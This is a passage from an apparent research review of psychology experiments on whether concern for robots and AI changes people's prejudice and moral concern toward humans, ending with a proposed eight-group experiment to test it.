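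In the first study, 181 Americans rated how anxious robots and various human groups made them. Those who were more anxious about robots were less anxious about human outgroups (a correlation of −0.18), less likely to refuse to live near them (−0.16) and less prejudiced against immigrants (−0.25). Before running their main regressions, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from all of that person's answers. This corrects for a habit of choosing high numbers, but it also lowers the correlations, as asking people to divide a fixed number of points among groups does.

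Jackson and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment that randomly assigned people to read either that robots were taking more and more human jobs or that the threat was largely a myth. Among the 323 people analyzed, those who read that robots were taking jobs named fewer outgroups as a source of anxiety (12 percent of those listed, compared with 17 percent). They also rejected fewer groups as neighbors (an average of 0.38 out of four, compared with 0.59). Both differences were about 0.22 standard deviations and barely statistically significant (P = 0.044 and 0.048).

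The researchers had excluded another 75 people who answered questions about the articles incorrectly. If one article was easier to misremember, the exclusions could have left different kinds of people in the two groups. There was also no neutral article for comparison, so any difference between the groups might have arisen because reading that robots were a myth increased prejudice.

Later experiments addressed some of these doubts. A subtle reminder of robots on a questionnaire made people more accepting of outgroup members as leaders and relatives. In an economic simulation, people who had robots in mind set more equal wages for ingroup and outgroup members. In the last two studies, panhumanism statistically accounted for the lower prejudice, although that doesn't prove panhumanism caused it.

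The benefit may not last when people actually lose their jobs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* describes automation straining relations with immigrants, whom workers often see as competitors for the remaining jobs. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, Jackson and colleagues also found high levels of prejudice in the countries that were automating fastest. They suggest that people blame one another when jobs disappear gradually with no obvious cause, but feel solidarity when they can see robots replacing humans.

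These experiments raised awareness of robots rather than concern for them and, if anything, presented robots as rivals. The new goodwill among humans may have depended on excluding robots. Waytz worried that a person who lost all hatred of outgroups might also lose some love of the ingroup. Something similar could happen if people stopped seeing robots as outsiders, in which case concern for AI would weaken solidarity among people without using up any compassion.

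That possibility fits Kim and McGill's results. Participants thought better of humans when the emotional robot seemed superhuman and worse of them when it seemed comparable to a person. Advocates for AI who argue that it is just like us might do more harm than those who argue that a very different being could still have interests. This is only a prediction, because no one in either set of experiments read such an argument.

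### Treating AI well or badly

Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, argue that how people treat AI carries over into how they treat one another. When someone sees an AI as conscious, dealing with it activates some of the same schemas, or mental templates, that she uses with people. A boy who gets used to shouting at a humanlike assistant might start shouting at his sister, while learning to be patient with it might make him more patient with her. Maine's legislators likewise assumed that kindness to animals carries over to people.

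This is a theory about how existing findings fit together, not a new experiment. It predicts that concern for AI and concern for humans will support each other in people who treat AI kindly, and that treating AI cruelly will do harm even if AI feels nothing. On Kim and McGill's account, by contrast, merely seeing a humanlike mind in a machine can worsen a person's view of humans, however politely she treats the machine.

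An experiment could separate the two accounts by having some people treat a humanlike AI kindly and others treat the same AI rudely, then observing how each group treats a stranger. Guingrich and Graziano have also conducted a randomized study of companion chatbot use over time, which appears in PRISM Global's *AI Companions*. According to the study's title, it examines whether seeing a chatbot as humanlike helps explain the chatbot's social effects. Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot can show the effects of using it, but that alone can't show the effects of seeing it as humanlike.

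### Changing or revealing concern for AI

The AI Harm Game tests whether people will harm an AI for money. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played three rounds with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. In each round, participants could harm the AI for a small bonus or turn the bonus down. The AI vividly simulated suffering if they harmed it and thanked them if they didn't. On average, participants chose harm in 1.4 of the three rounds (about 47 percent), and they did so less often in later rounds. Most doubted that AI could suffer.

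Their reluctance may have come from moral concern, or they may just have found the simulated suffering unpleasant to read. More selfish participants and those who scored higher on psychopathy were more willing to harm the AI. Since psychopathy involves callousness toward people, this suggests that those who are cold toward humans tend to be colder toward AI as well. But this finding only compares people with different lasting traits. Players weighed harming the AI against their own earnings and had no chance to help a person, so the game can't show whether sparing the AI made anyone less kind to humans.

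*Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities* (Ladak, Wilks and Anthis, 2023) describes two experiments that tried to raise concern for nonhumans by having people imagine their feelings. In one, 271 Americans read about a farmed pig that lived in a crowded shed until slaughter. In the other, 273 read about a future "emulation," a software copy of a human brain, which worked in a factory until its owners shut it down as obsolete. Some participants tried to imagine how the pig or emulation felt, some tried to stay objective, and others had no instructions.

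On a scale from 1 to 7, average moral concern for farmed pigs was 5.12 among participants who imagined the pig's feelings, 4.93 among those who stayed objective and 4.72 among those given no instructions. For emulations, the averages were 3.95, 4.04 and 4.05, in the same order. Neither set of differences was significant. Imagining the feelings produced more empathy than staying objective, but not more moral concern overall. Ladak and colleagues suggest that objectivity may have its own benefit, because a detached reader can reason that a being's species or the material its mind runs on shouldn't matter.

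The researchers asked about moral concern for "other people" and "family," but they averaged those answers with answers about dogs, trees, rocks and, in the emulation experiment, pigs, and used the average only as a control variable. Adjusting for it reduced the effects of empathy and felt closeness in the pig experiment by about a third, so some of the added concern may have been general. It made little difference in the emulation experiment. The data are public, so someone could analyze the answers about people separately. But because the instructions didn't raise concern for AI, that analysis couldn't show how raising it affects concern for humans.

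An argument from an AI changed more minds. In an online experiment with 400 Americans, GPT-4o spent four rounds of conversation trying to persuade each participant that harming either a chimpanzee or a "digital human" would be as wrong as harming an ordinary person. The digital humans were imaginary future simulations of people, and the instructions described them as able to suffer exactly as people do. Participants rated the harm from 0 to 100, where 100 meant as bad as harming a typical human:

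| Being | Before | After | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 83.9 | 87.6 | 0.36 |
| Digital human | 44.4 | 56.9 | 0.59 |

The larger gain for digital humans may reflect how little people had thought about them. It may also have been easier to raise a low rating than one already above 80. Participants came to believe more strongly that digital humans could suffer, and this belief predicted well how wrong they thought it was to harm digital humans. Some participants may also have given the answers the researchers seemed to want, especially because they saw their earlier answers and decided whether to change them.

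The experiment did not measure concern for people separately, and its scale would have hidden any loss. Let *D* be how bad a participant thinks it is to harm a digital human and *H* how bad it is to harm an ordinary one. The rating is then:

*R* = 100 × *D* ÷ *H*

An increase from 44.4 to 56.9 could mean that *D* rose by 28 percent while *H* stayed the same, or that *H* fell by 22 percent while *D* stayed the same. The second explanation seems unlikely, because GPT-4o argued for digital humans, not against people. But it can't be ruled out, because the scale always puts humans at 100.

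### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments raised moral concern for AI and then reported what happened to concern for people. One that did could adapt the design proposed earlier for animals, with at least four groups reading or discussing material of similar length:

- The case for AI welfare, stressing how much AI resembles humans.
- The case for AI welfare, stressing that very different beings can have interests too.
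- The case for helping a neglected group of people, such as night-shift cleaners.
- A neutral subject, such as the history of bridges.

If regard for people fell only when the material stressed resemblance, Kim and McGill's assimilation would explain this better than limited compassion. If it fell equally after both cases for AI welfare but not after the case for the cleaners, competition between humans and AI would be a more likely explanation. The researchers would first have to check that the material raised moral concern and not just fear or admiration. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) offer a useful starting point because they separately varied whether an AI seemed sentient and whether it seemed autonomous. People attributed more mind to the AI when it was described as sentient.

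Half of each group would then answer in an unlimited format and half in a limited one. In the unlimited format, participants would rate AI, family, friends, strangers and foreigners separately. They would also receive $10 to divide among AI welfare research, a food bank and themselves. In the limited format, they would divide 100 points among the same groups and have to give the whole $10 to AI welfare research and the food bank.

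The option to keep money is essential, because it shows where a gift to AI came from. Suppose that people who read about bridges give 50 cents to AI welfare research and $3 to the food bank. The case for AI welfare then raises the average gift to AI by $1:

| Result in the unlimited format | AI welfare research | Food bank | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading about bridges | $0.50 | $3.00 | $6.50 |
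| The gift to AI comes from participants' own money | $1.50 | $3.00 | $5.50 |
| The gift to AI comes from people in need | $1.50 | $2.00 | $6.50 |
| Participants also become less generous to people | $1.50 | $1.50 | $7.00 |

The limited format could not distinguish these results, but it would show how people prioritize when they have to choose. With several human groups on the list, it would also show whether people take the points they give AI from relatives or from foreigners.

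The questions about people should come in a seemingly unrelated survey, as in Kim and McGill's first experiment, so that participants don't guess the purpose. The researchers could also ask an open question about which problems the government should deal with, since people who have stopped thinking about low pay might still rate it as important when asked about it directly.

An experiment with four kinds of material and two formats would have eight groups. By the earlier sample-size formula, it would need about 400 people per group, or 3,200 in all, to reliably detect an effect as large as the one on gifts to Habitat for Humanity. With as many participants as Hoes and Gilardi had, each group would have 1,350 people, enough to reliably detect a loss of about an eighth of a standard deviation.
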